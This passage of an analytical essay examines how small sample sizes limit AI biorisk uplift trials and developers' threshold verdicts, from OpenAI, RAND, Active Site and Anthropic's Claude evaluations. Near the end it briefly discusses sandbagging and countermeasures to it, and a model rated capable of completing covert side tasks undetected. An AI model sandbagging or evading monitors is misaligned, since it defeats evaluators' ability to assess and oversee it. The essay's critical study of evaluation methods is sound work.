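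Hong and colleagues did not correct these results for multiple comparisons, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill and a correction would therefore be overly conservative. With four secondary outcomes, the Bonferroni cut-off would have been 0.0125, and the result for regular attenders would not have been significant. OpenAI had corrected its results two years earlier. If developers decide whether to correct after seeing the results, they can make a borderline finding of danger appear or disappear, so they have to decide beforehand. Hong and colleagues finalized their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

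### Pooling tasks and counting steps

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model to get more information from the same participants. The model accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. It assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, so a result on one task also affects the estimates for the others.

For a typical task of this kind, the estimated effect of AI was to multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model and its prior are right. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. For completing the three core tasks, the estimated multiplier was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

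Pooling raised the lower end of the interval considerably. On a logarithmic scale, the interval for a typical task is about half as wide as the one for the main outcome. Without pooling, narrowing the interval that much would take between three and four times as many completions. The upper end is 2.62 in both intervals by coincidence. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, and the gain in precision depends on assuming that the tasks are related. The analysis also estimates something slightly different from the main outcome, namely help with a typical task rather than with a whole sequence.

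For the second additional analysis, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded the last one each participant completed. Unlike a pass-fail outcome, this measure distinguishes someone who failed at the final step from someone who never started. At 21 of the 22 steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the control group. The probability that AI helped people progress further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

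Those 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people have to complete earlier steps to reach later ones, so a group that starts ahead will usually stay ahead. None of the four probabilities reaches 97.5%, so the 95% interval for each task includes no effect. The two additional analyses suggest a modest benefit that the main outcome could not have detected, but they cannot establish it.

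### What the forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecast was 12% completion with the internet and 27% with AI. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest. Virologists were furthest off, but their median is uncertain because there were only 17 of them.

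The last column of the table below gives the approximate power the trial would have had if each forecast had been right.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI | Trial's power if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 76% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 45% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | |

If the superforecasters had been exactly right that AI would double the completion rate, the trial would probably have missed it.

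The trial gave good evidence against the higher forecasts. The 95% interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from 2% to about 13%, far below 27%. But the trial could not determine how a low rate with AI compares with a low rate without it.

The main result is also some evidence against smaller effects. Given nine completions in total, a split of four to five is about 2.5 times as probable if AI has no effect as if it doubles the rate. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely beforehand would now put the chance of no effect at about 71%. If the alternative is that AI triples the rate, the split is 6.5 times as probable with no effect, and that chance rises to about 87%.

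The forecasters reacted cautiously. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how hypothetical results would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If a repeat of the trial found 25% completion with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A repeat with 153 people would have about a 97% chance of detecting a difference that large, so the trial's design is adequate for detecting an effect that would substantially change the forecasters' estimates.

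The trial is much less suited to detecting the gradual change that forecasters expect. Their median forecast for the AI group is 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in one in 2030. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11% would take about 510 people per group.

### RAND's teams

The RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), used teams instead of individuals. According to Walsh, RAND recruited 15 teams of three and asked each to plan an attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had one chatbot and a second had another, and RAND compared both with teams that had only the internet. Experts scored the plans, and the researchers found no significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot.

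When people work in teams, the sample size is the number of teams. If eight teams have chatbots and four do not, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.6 standard deviations, more than twice that of OpenAI's study before correction. The four scenarios add variation unless the analysis accounts for them.

Differences between teams were also large. Some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safeguards, so partway through, the researchers added a team with extensive experience of language models. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team appeared to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. The more teams differ in this way, the larger a chatbot's effect has to be for a trial to detect it.

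RAND announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement because the study looked only at planning. With only a dozen teams, the study could also have missed a substantial benefit from the models. None of the teams produced a plan that the experts thought likely to succeed. That result is more reassuring than the comparison between teams with and without language models, although it also comes from few teams and older models.

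### Many tasks per person

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) got much more precise estimates from fewer people. Over two months, ten participants without a scientific background answered difficult biology questions on computers, alternating between questions with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer coding task each, with or without AI.

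Across all the tasks, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as 4.16 times more accurate, which treats the odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies.

The ten participants gave nearly 400 answers to 206 questions, with two people answering most questions. If all the answers were independent and half came from each condition, the trial could detect a rise from 5% to about 12% with 80% power. Each person also answered questions in both conditions, so differences in ability largely canceled out.

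The design has the same limit as repeated attempts at a benchmark question. If P people each answer T questions with AI and T without, the variance of the average gain is approximately

(τ² + 2σ²/T)/P,

where τ² measures how much the benefit of AI differs between people and σ² is the variance of a single answer. More questions reduce only the second term. If the benefit had a standard deviation of 10 points between people, ten participants with about 20 answers in each condition would give a standard error of 4.4 points, and unlimited questions would lower it only to 3.2. The observed gain of about 12 points is large enough to survive this. A smaller gain might not be, and ten people are too few to show how much novices differ in what they get out of AI.

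AI improved results on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a long task with only 15 participants, where those without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%. A trial with about seven people per group can detect only effects of around 1.4 standard deviations or more, so this result is also inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that AI didn't help because everyone received the key scientific paper and so needed AI less for finding information. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

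Low power alone can't explain why AI helped much more on computers than in Active Site's laboratory. Both trials tested novices with models from mid-2025, and the upper end of Active Site's interval, 2.62, is below the 3.4-fold gain on computers. The trials measured different outcomes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that gains on written questions do not carry over fully to practical work. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, because newer models, better tools and more skilled users could change it.

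### Ten employees at Los Alamos

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure. Three of the five who had ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet group had succeeded. Staff briefly helped people who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups.

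Three people with AI succeeded and one in the internet group did, which gives a one-sided Fisher p-value of 0.26. With five people in each group, a result is significant at the 5% level only if at least four people with AI succeed and nobody in the internet group does, or if all five with AI succeed and one in the internet group does. If two people in the internet group had succeeded, not even five successes with AI would have been significant.

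Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot lacked statistical power. They argue that uplift studies should not aim for it because people differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They prefer detailed observation of how people use AI and where it misleads them. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment did not have.

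Such observations can help developers understand how uplift happens and where safeguards might work, but they are less useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that uplift studies do not currently inform a "go/no-go" decision. Developers' safety policies, however, do require a decision about safeguards. Under the must-demonstrate rule, a purely descriptive study would leave the model classified as below the threshold almost by default.

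Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. This makes uplift easier to detect if AI enables many people to succeed, but if it enables only a few, the trial has the same problem as Active Site's and may need hundreds of participants. They also recommend recording progress through separate stages, which reduces that risk.

### How the trials compare

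The minimum detectable effects below are approximate and assume a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. "SD" stands for standard deviations.

| Trial | Size | Result | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 25 per group, in two cohorts | Accuracy up 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant after correction | 0.7 SD for one test; 1.1 SD after correcting for 50 |
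| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | About 8 teams with chatbots, 4 without | No significant difference | 1.6 SD |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 5 per group | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without, on first attempt | None: even a rise from 20% to 100% would be missed 26% of the time |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 77 with AI, 76 without | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | A rise from 6.6% to about 20% |
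| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 10 people with nearly 400 answers, plus 47 on coding tasks | About 17% with AI, 5% without | A rise from 5% to about 12%, if the 400 answers are independent |

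## What have developers concluded from small groups of experts and participants?

Anthropic has drawn opposite kinds of conclusions from similarly small groups of people. In 2025 it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices obtain a biological weapon. In 2026 it concluded that three later, more capable models were below the higher threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, although it called one of those judgments unclear. The 2025 decision follows the must-rule-out rule, while the later ones are closer to the must-demonstrate rule, under which a small panel or trial helps the developer.

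### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without proof

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial the company ran before releasing Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

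With nine people per group, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.2 standard deviations, and the trial would miss a gain of 0.7 standard deviations more than half the time. The observed gain was large enough to detect despite the small sample, but its exact size remained very uncertain because the 95% interval for a difference between groups of nine extends about one standard deviation either way.

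Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger protections. However, the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Anthropic therefore applied the protections as a precaution and kept the option of removing them if further testing showed they were unnecessary. It released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary protections.

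Under this rule, a trial with nine people per group could hardly have cleared Opus 4. The trial could have ruled out a gain of half a standard deviation only if the group with Claude had scored about 0.3 standard deviations worse than the group without it.

Anthropic has kept to this approach for known weapons. In June 2026 it wrote that it would place its new model Claude Mythos 5 in that category by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary". The safeguards already existed by then, so the precaution was less burdensome than it had been the first time.

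Anthropic also did not treat a small negative result as reassuring. In 2024 it ran a laboratory trial with eight people and saw no sign that Claude helped. If the groups were equal in size and the outcome was pass or fail, the difference could have been statistically significant only if all four people with Claude had succeeded and all four without it had failed. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet, which left little room for improvement. Anthropic called the experiment "very small", said it gave no strong evidence either way, and announced that it was co-sponsoring a larger one.

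### Mythos Preview: a written rule for expert ratings

The threshold for novel weapons is higher. When Anthropic finished testing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a model reached that threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The model's *System Card* (2026), in which Anthropic reports its test results, concludes that Mythos Preview was below the threshold because its open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgment were limited.

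Part of the evidence came from specialists who tried to plan a high-casualty weapon with the model's help. They rated that help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic's rule was to treat a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful signal that the model might have reached the threshold. The median rating was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

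This rule uses the raw score, with no allowance for chance in which experts took part. Anthropic had "over a dozen" experts. If there were 13, at least five would have had to give the model a 4 to meet the rule. Even if 40% of all such experts would give it a 4, a panel of 13 would include at least five of them only about 65% of the time.

The result, however, was far from the cut-off. If a third of all comparable experts would have given a 4, the chance that none of the 13 did is about 0.5%. The panel was therefore large enough to satisfy even a must-rule-out rule, provided the experts were representative and judged independently.

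This is not true of chemical weapons, for which Anthropic had two experts. Even if both had given a 4, they would have been one short of the minimum of three. Two ratings below 4 are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 78% of chemistry experts giving a 4.

In a second test, ten biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons experience each had up to 16 hours to use the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if even one plan had been credible, substantially improved by the model, and clearly better than plans made with earlier models. No plan was judged both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. By the zero-success formula, the true success rate among such people could still be as high as 26%.

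Even a benchmark that a single success can trigger is less sensitive when fewer people take part. If 5% of such biologists could produce a credible plan with the model, a trial with ten participants would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a trial with 50 would have a 92% chance.

The third test shows that a small trial can be enough when the result is far from the benchmark. Twelve biologists with Mythos Preview and six with only the internet wrote protocols for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The benchmark was an average below 1.8 errors, and the group with the model averaged 4.3. Nobody made fewer than two critical errors, and at most two people in the group with the model made fewer than four. Whatever the individual scores were, a standard 95% confidence interval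 around that group's average could not have included 1.8.

This third test concerned a known virus, so it was relevant to the lower threshold. Anthropic applied the safeguards for known weapons even though the group had missed the benchmark by a wide margin.

### Mythos 5: below the threshold, but close

Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons either. Anthropic called this conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and placed the model near the threshold.

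In the human tests, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three with only the internet. A comparison between groups of these sizes has a minimum detectable effect of about 1.7 standard deviations. Anthropic reported "significant uplift" over the internet group, without giving an interval or saying whether "significant" meant statistically significant.

Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, also planned catastrophic biological attacks. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Zero successes from five teams are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, compared with 26% for the ten individuals in Mythos Preview's test. Fifteen people took part instead of ten, but they produced half as many plans. Teams may well be a more realistic model of the threat, but having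 fewer plans makes the estimate less precise.

The strongest evidence of danger came from a defensive exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, used Mythos 5 to develop a strategy for protecting rice against an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant diseases, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. The teams finished in 16 hours what graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

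The worrying result in this exercise was that specialists had no visible advantage, and the small sample made that result more likely because a test with three teams on each side will often miss an advantage that exists. Luck would have been an unlikely explanation only if all three specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, which would happen 5% of the time if specialist knowledge made no difference. Under the same assumption, at least two generalist teams would beat every specialist team 20% of the time. Every team also had the model, so the exercise did not measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

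Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. Anthropic also discounted strong results in short tests because, in its experience, AI performs worse in real work. It concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise, but could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a novel biological weapon.

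Although the model counted as below the threshold, Anthropic gave it some of the protections designed for the danger above it. Anthropic added classifiers that restrict access to advanced biology research in Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, and planned to give only vetted users access to the full capabilities.

### Mythos 5.1: three chemists

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had "determined" that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold. This wording is firmer than what it used for Mythos 5, although the new model was modestly more capable. Anthropic's main reason was that Mythos 5.1 had not significantly improved on the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below the threshold.

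Three chemistry experts rated the model on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The average is 2, with a 95% interval wider than the entire scale. None of the three gave it a 4, but that result is compatible with up to 63% of chemistry experts doing so. The disagreement may also reflect differences in how the three used the model, which the average doesn't show.

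The biology experts gave a median rating of 2, and those who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to or worse than Mythos 5. Anthropic also repeated the rice exercise with five biologists. The two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With two teams against three, no ranking could have shown a specialist advantage at the 5% level, because the specialist teams would take the top two places by luck 10% of the time.

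Outside reviewers agreed, based on the published evidence, that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross the threshold, but they objected that the verdict relies too heavily on subjective evaluations by a small group, possibly fewer than ten experts, of whom three assessed chemical weapons. They urged Anthropic to recruit more experts and found it highly concerning that no third party had assessed the chemical and biological risks, as METR had done for the automation of AI research. The reviewers' agreement adds little statistical evidence because they reviewed the same ratings and had no new data.

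A fairly small panel can support a limited claim. If none of eight independent ratings is a 4, that is enough to rule out, at the 5% level, that a third of comparable experts would give one. But each kind of weapon would need its own eight ratings, and Anthropic had three for chemistry.

Anthropic gives 95% intervals for several automated tests of Mythos 5.1, including a virology benchmark, but none for the expert ratings or the rice exercise. It considers the automated tests insufficient to decide the matter, so it relies most on evidence reported without intervals.

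The automated tests have sampling problems too. In one, models and 57 people from the top of the American job market tried to design RNA sequences. A model's result counts as notable if it exceeds the 75th percentile of the human scores. With 57 people, that cut-off could be anywhere from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of the population they represent. Each model also made eight attempts at the same challenge, so its results are weak evidence of how it would do on other design problems.

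| Model | People in the main tests | Conclusion | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Could not rule out the threshold for known weapons | Stronger protections applied |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Over a dozen biology experts and 2 in chemistry; trials with 12 against 6, and with 10 | Below the threshold for novel weapons | Those for known weapons |
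| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 5 teams of three; 7 chemists against 3; 6 biologists in the rice exercise | Below, but "much less clear" | Those for known weapons, plus limits on advanced biology |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 3 chemistry experts, a biology panel, 5 biologists in the rice exercise | "Determined" to be below | Same as Mythos 5 |

A developer's conclusion about one model can also depend on its conclusion about an earlier one. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons but not novel ones, and noted that it was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Such comparisons are reasonable and save effort, but if the small tests of the first model failed to show that it had crossed a capability threshold, the error carries over to every model that Anthropic clears by comparison.

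Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, warns that people could misuse biological capabilities at this level to create dangerous weapons, but it does not state whether the model crosses the threshold.

### How the threshold changed

Between April and June 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that currently limits the development of such weapons. To meet the new threshold, a model must let a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

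Anthropic had said in advance that a change was likely. In April, it conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help, because they made people more productive in general. It wrote that by significant help it had always meant a major step in what threat actors could do, such as they would gain from constant access to a world-leading expert.

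The change probably mattered more for Mythos 5 than any increase in sample size would have. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors producing novel weapons. By June, Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 could materially improve such a team's chances, which would look like crossing the old threshold if its wording were read literally. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's second Risk Report, in August, likewise says that its models more broadly may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

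The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also argues that developers should need much stronger grounds than they do now for changing a rule, especially when a model is about to trigger it. Still, Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions seem good to him. He expects developers to act cautiously when a model is obviously risky but technically below a threshold, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

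The new wording also makes large tests harder to run, because a trial of substitution needs world-leading specialists for comparison, and by definition few exist. The rice exercise for Mythos 5 included two. A trial of "significant help" can instead compare ordinary biologists with and without AI, and a developer willing to pay can recruit hundreds of them.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

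OpenAI's leaders can be more cautious than its indicative thresholds require. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the safeguards for High biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic took the same approach with Opus 4. After its 2024 trial, OpenAI had interpreted an inconclusive result in the opposite way, as "at most a mild uplift".

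Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, which allows for a result between safe and dangerous. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical capability level. The lower threshold partly compensates for small tests, because a model that scores too low by chance may still reach it.

Active Site's laboratory trial used both companies' models together with Anthropic's, so it cannot support a verdict on any single one.

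Meta judged its Code World Model by comparing it with other open models. If a developer treats finding no clear difference in such a comparison as proof that a model adds no risk, it is applying a must-demonstrate rule. Small benchmarks then favor the developer because they are less likely to show a clear difference.

Shanghai AI Lab came closest to requiring that a threshold be ruled out when it reported that it could not rule out its "yellow zone" for most models. Rules therefore differ between developers, and can also differ between one company's thresholds, as Anthropic's do for known and novel weapons.

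### Incentive, effect and intent

None of these cases provides evidence that a developer kept a test small to get a favorable verdict. No developer's document records such a decision, and even sharp critics have not alleged one. Marcus, who accused OpenAI of underreporting a risk in its 2024 trial, thought the company had probably done so by accident.

Developers still have an incentive to run small tests, because under the must-demonstrate rule a smaller test costs less and is more likely to clear a model that is over the threshold. The risk of missing such a model doesn't depend on why the test was small. If Anthropic recruited only three chemists, its test would be equally likely to miss a crossing whether no others were available or it wanted to avoid finding one.

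Someone could cite the trend in Anthropic's numbers as a sign of intent. The control group fell from 11 people in a virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5 to six in the trial for Mythos Preview and three in the chemistry trial for Mythos 5. The planning trial went from ten individuals to five teams, and Anthropic's table of tests for Mythos 5.1 does not list a planning trial.

Developers run different kinds of trial and give practical reasons for keeping them small or leaving them out. Anthropic writes that it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Because trials take a long time, Anthropic ran those for Mythos Preview on an earlier version of the model. OpenAI cited cost, time and the danger of teaching more people about biological threats.

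Anthropic's first reason is sound only if its existing assessment is reliable. A developer confident that a model is below a threshold will see little value in another trial, but without the trial it is less likely to discover that it was wrong. This could make tests consistently small even if no developer intends to mislead.

Several of Anthropic's actions are hard to reconcile with a strategy of testing as little as possible. It accepted the burden of stronger safeguards for Opus 4 without proof that they were necessary, restricted access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities after clearing the model, and helped pay for a larger laboratory trial that could have produced an unwelcome result. It also published the sizes of many of its groups, so outsiders can calculate what the tests could have missed. These actions are evidence against deliberate manipulation in general, but they cannot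 show why any particular trial was small.

A larger sample does not always make an adverse verdict more likely, either. To argue that Mythos 5 could not replace its researchers, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of the model and looked for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. If Anthropic examines more uses this way, it will find more examples that support the verdict "below". Without a count of the same mistakes in human work, readers cannot tell from the number how far the model falls short.

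Evidence about intent would have to come from inside the companies. Planning documents could show what effect a trial was designed to detect, whether staff proposed a larger trial and, if so, why managers rejected it. Recruitment records could show whether a developer stopped adding participants after seeing favorable early results. An outside auditor could request both sets of records. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of the company's risk reports but had not done so by August 2026, according to The Next Web.

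## Which errors would remain if the tests were larger?

Adding items, attempts or participants reduces random error, which comes from chance, but not systematic error, which pushes the result in the same direction every time evaluators run the test. A critic could therefore argue that sample size is a minor issue, and that developers should spend money on improving their tests before enlarging them.

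### A more precise wrong answer

Suppose a model's true success rate is 55% and the danger threshold is 50%. The evaluators use poor prompts and give the model too little time, which lowers its measured rate by 10 percentage points, so it scores 45% on average.

With 100 items, the 95% interval extends about 10 points either way and includes the true 55% nearly half the time. With 10,000 items it extends about 1 point either way, typically from 44% to 46%, and practically never includes the truth. If B is the systematic error, the typical total error is

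√(B² + p(1 − p)/n),

which comes to 15 points with 20 items, 11.2 with 100 and 10.0 with 10,000.

The larger test can make a wrong verdict more likely. Under the must-rule-out rule with a 5% standard, evaluators clear the model if it solves 41 or fewer of 100 items, which happens about 24% of the time. With 10,000 items, the cut-off is 4,917, and they clear it almost every time. This rule guards best against small samples, but it gives no protection here because it allows only for sampling error.

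### Poor elicitation lowers the score

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a hacking test in which GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited only 5% of a set of memory errors called buffer overflows. After Google researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Sampling error could not explain a gap that large, because even with only 20 items, the 95% interval around 5% would have extended only to about 25%.

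Other gains from extra computing are smaller. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more computing than evaluators usually allow. Raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, rose by a similar amount between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On a software test and a medical test, extra computing added only 0.3 points.

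These averages are rough because the gains varied greatly between models and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct, so part of the gain comes from extra tries. Their most relevant result for dangerous capabilities is that, on 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Even with this generous limit, the tests understated what the models could do by an unknown amount.

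Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker, which favors the developer under every decision rule. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores than older ones at large budgets, so a tight budget can hide part of the improvement when a developer compares the two. The error would cancel out of that comparison only if poor elicitation lowered both scores equally.

Trials with people have the same problem, because the participants have to elicit the model's capabilities themselves. In Active Site's laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, so using the models more would probably not have been enough. Hong and colleagues suspect that effective use takes more prompting skill than the participants had. A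 trial with 1,500 similar novices would measure their success more precisely, but it would not show what skilled users could achieve.

A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) suggests training the model on examples of successful solutions, because a sandbagging model would then find it hard to keep failing. Barnett and Thiergart reply that this works only where humans can supply examples, which rules out capabilities beyond what people can do. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, but it also rated the model among its most capable at completing covert side tasks without detection.

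### Stand-in tasks can mislead in either direction

A stand-in task that is easier than the real one makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A harder one makes the model look safer than it is, and only this error favors the developer.

Active Site's trial suggests that written biology tests can overstate danger. Leading models had outperformed experts on some of these tests, but they did not significantly help novices complete the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

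The trial was itself only an approximation of a real attack, with errors in both directions. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, which made success easier than it would be for an attacker. They also barred participants from asking other people for help, which an attacker could do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear whether chemical and biological tests in general under- or overestimate risk.

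Kaur shows that a clean result on any number of test prompts places no upper limit on the harm rate in real use unless evaluators can link the test results to real use. Almost all the harm could come from requests that the test rarely includes. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure may give evaluators an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on.

Failing a test is therefore evidence that a model is safe only if the test is clearly easier than the real task and the model fails it clearly. Righetti applied these two conditions in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI had cited three multiple-choice tests in concluding that its model o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices with laboratory work.

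| Test | Easier than helping a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | Probably | No: it scored 81%, and experts with internet access about 79% |
| Tacit knowledge about biological threats | Plausibly | Unclear: it scored 69%, and OpenAI gave no expert score |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning how to copy and combine DNA) | Doubtful | It scored 39%, between guessing (20%) and experts (60%) |

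Cloning Scenarios had only 41 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points. Those questions were still enough to show that o1-preview scored below the experts' average. More questions would have made the gap more certain, but they would not have shown whether a novice building a weapon needs to solve such problems. The test's designers meant it for professional biologists doing original research.

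The experts had also used specialized DNA software that o1-preview lacked. When the US AI Safety Institute gave the model such tools, its cloning score did not clearly change. Evaluators have to check suspected elicitation errors, which can turn out to be small.

### Tests that most models pass

A benchmark is saturated when models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a review that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

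Confidence intervals do not show whether a test is saturated. On 100 items, the standard error is 5 points at a score of 50% but only 1.4 points at 98%, so scores near the ceiling look the most precise even though they are the least informative. If an older model scores 97% and a newer one 98%, the true gap in ability could still be large. A developer that clears new models by comparing them with old ones would benefit from this error.

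A developer cannot use a saturated test to rule out a capability, because a high score cannot support a claim of inability. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which benchmark tasks alone would have ruled out the ability to automate AI research. It then relied mainly on staff members' impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. By the zero-success formula, up to 17% of comparable employees could still believe that it could, and the employees surveyed could all be wrong. Test results also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the performance achieved with Anthropic's standard one.

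A test can stop being reassuring long before it is saturated. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the best models scored about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is far from saturation but well above the experts' average of about 22%. Evaluators can also learn from a saturated test, since *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* found that the transcripts of correctly solved items still contain information about a model's ability that the score does not capture.

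According to Righetti, developers treat a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety, but when a model passes, they can object that the test was too easy and write a harder one. If this continues, models could match experts on every available test while decision-makers still consider the evidence too weak to justify costly safeguards. Righetti proposes agreeing in advance on a test realistic enough that passing it would justify action.

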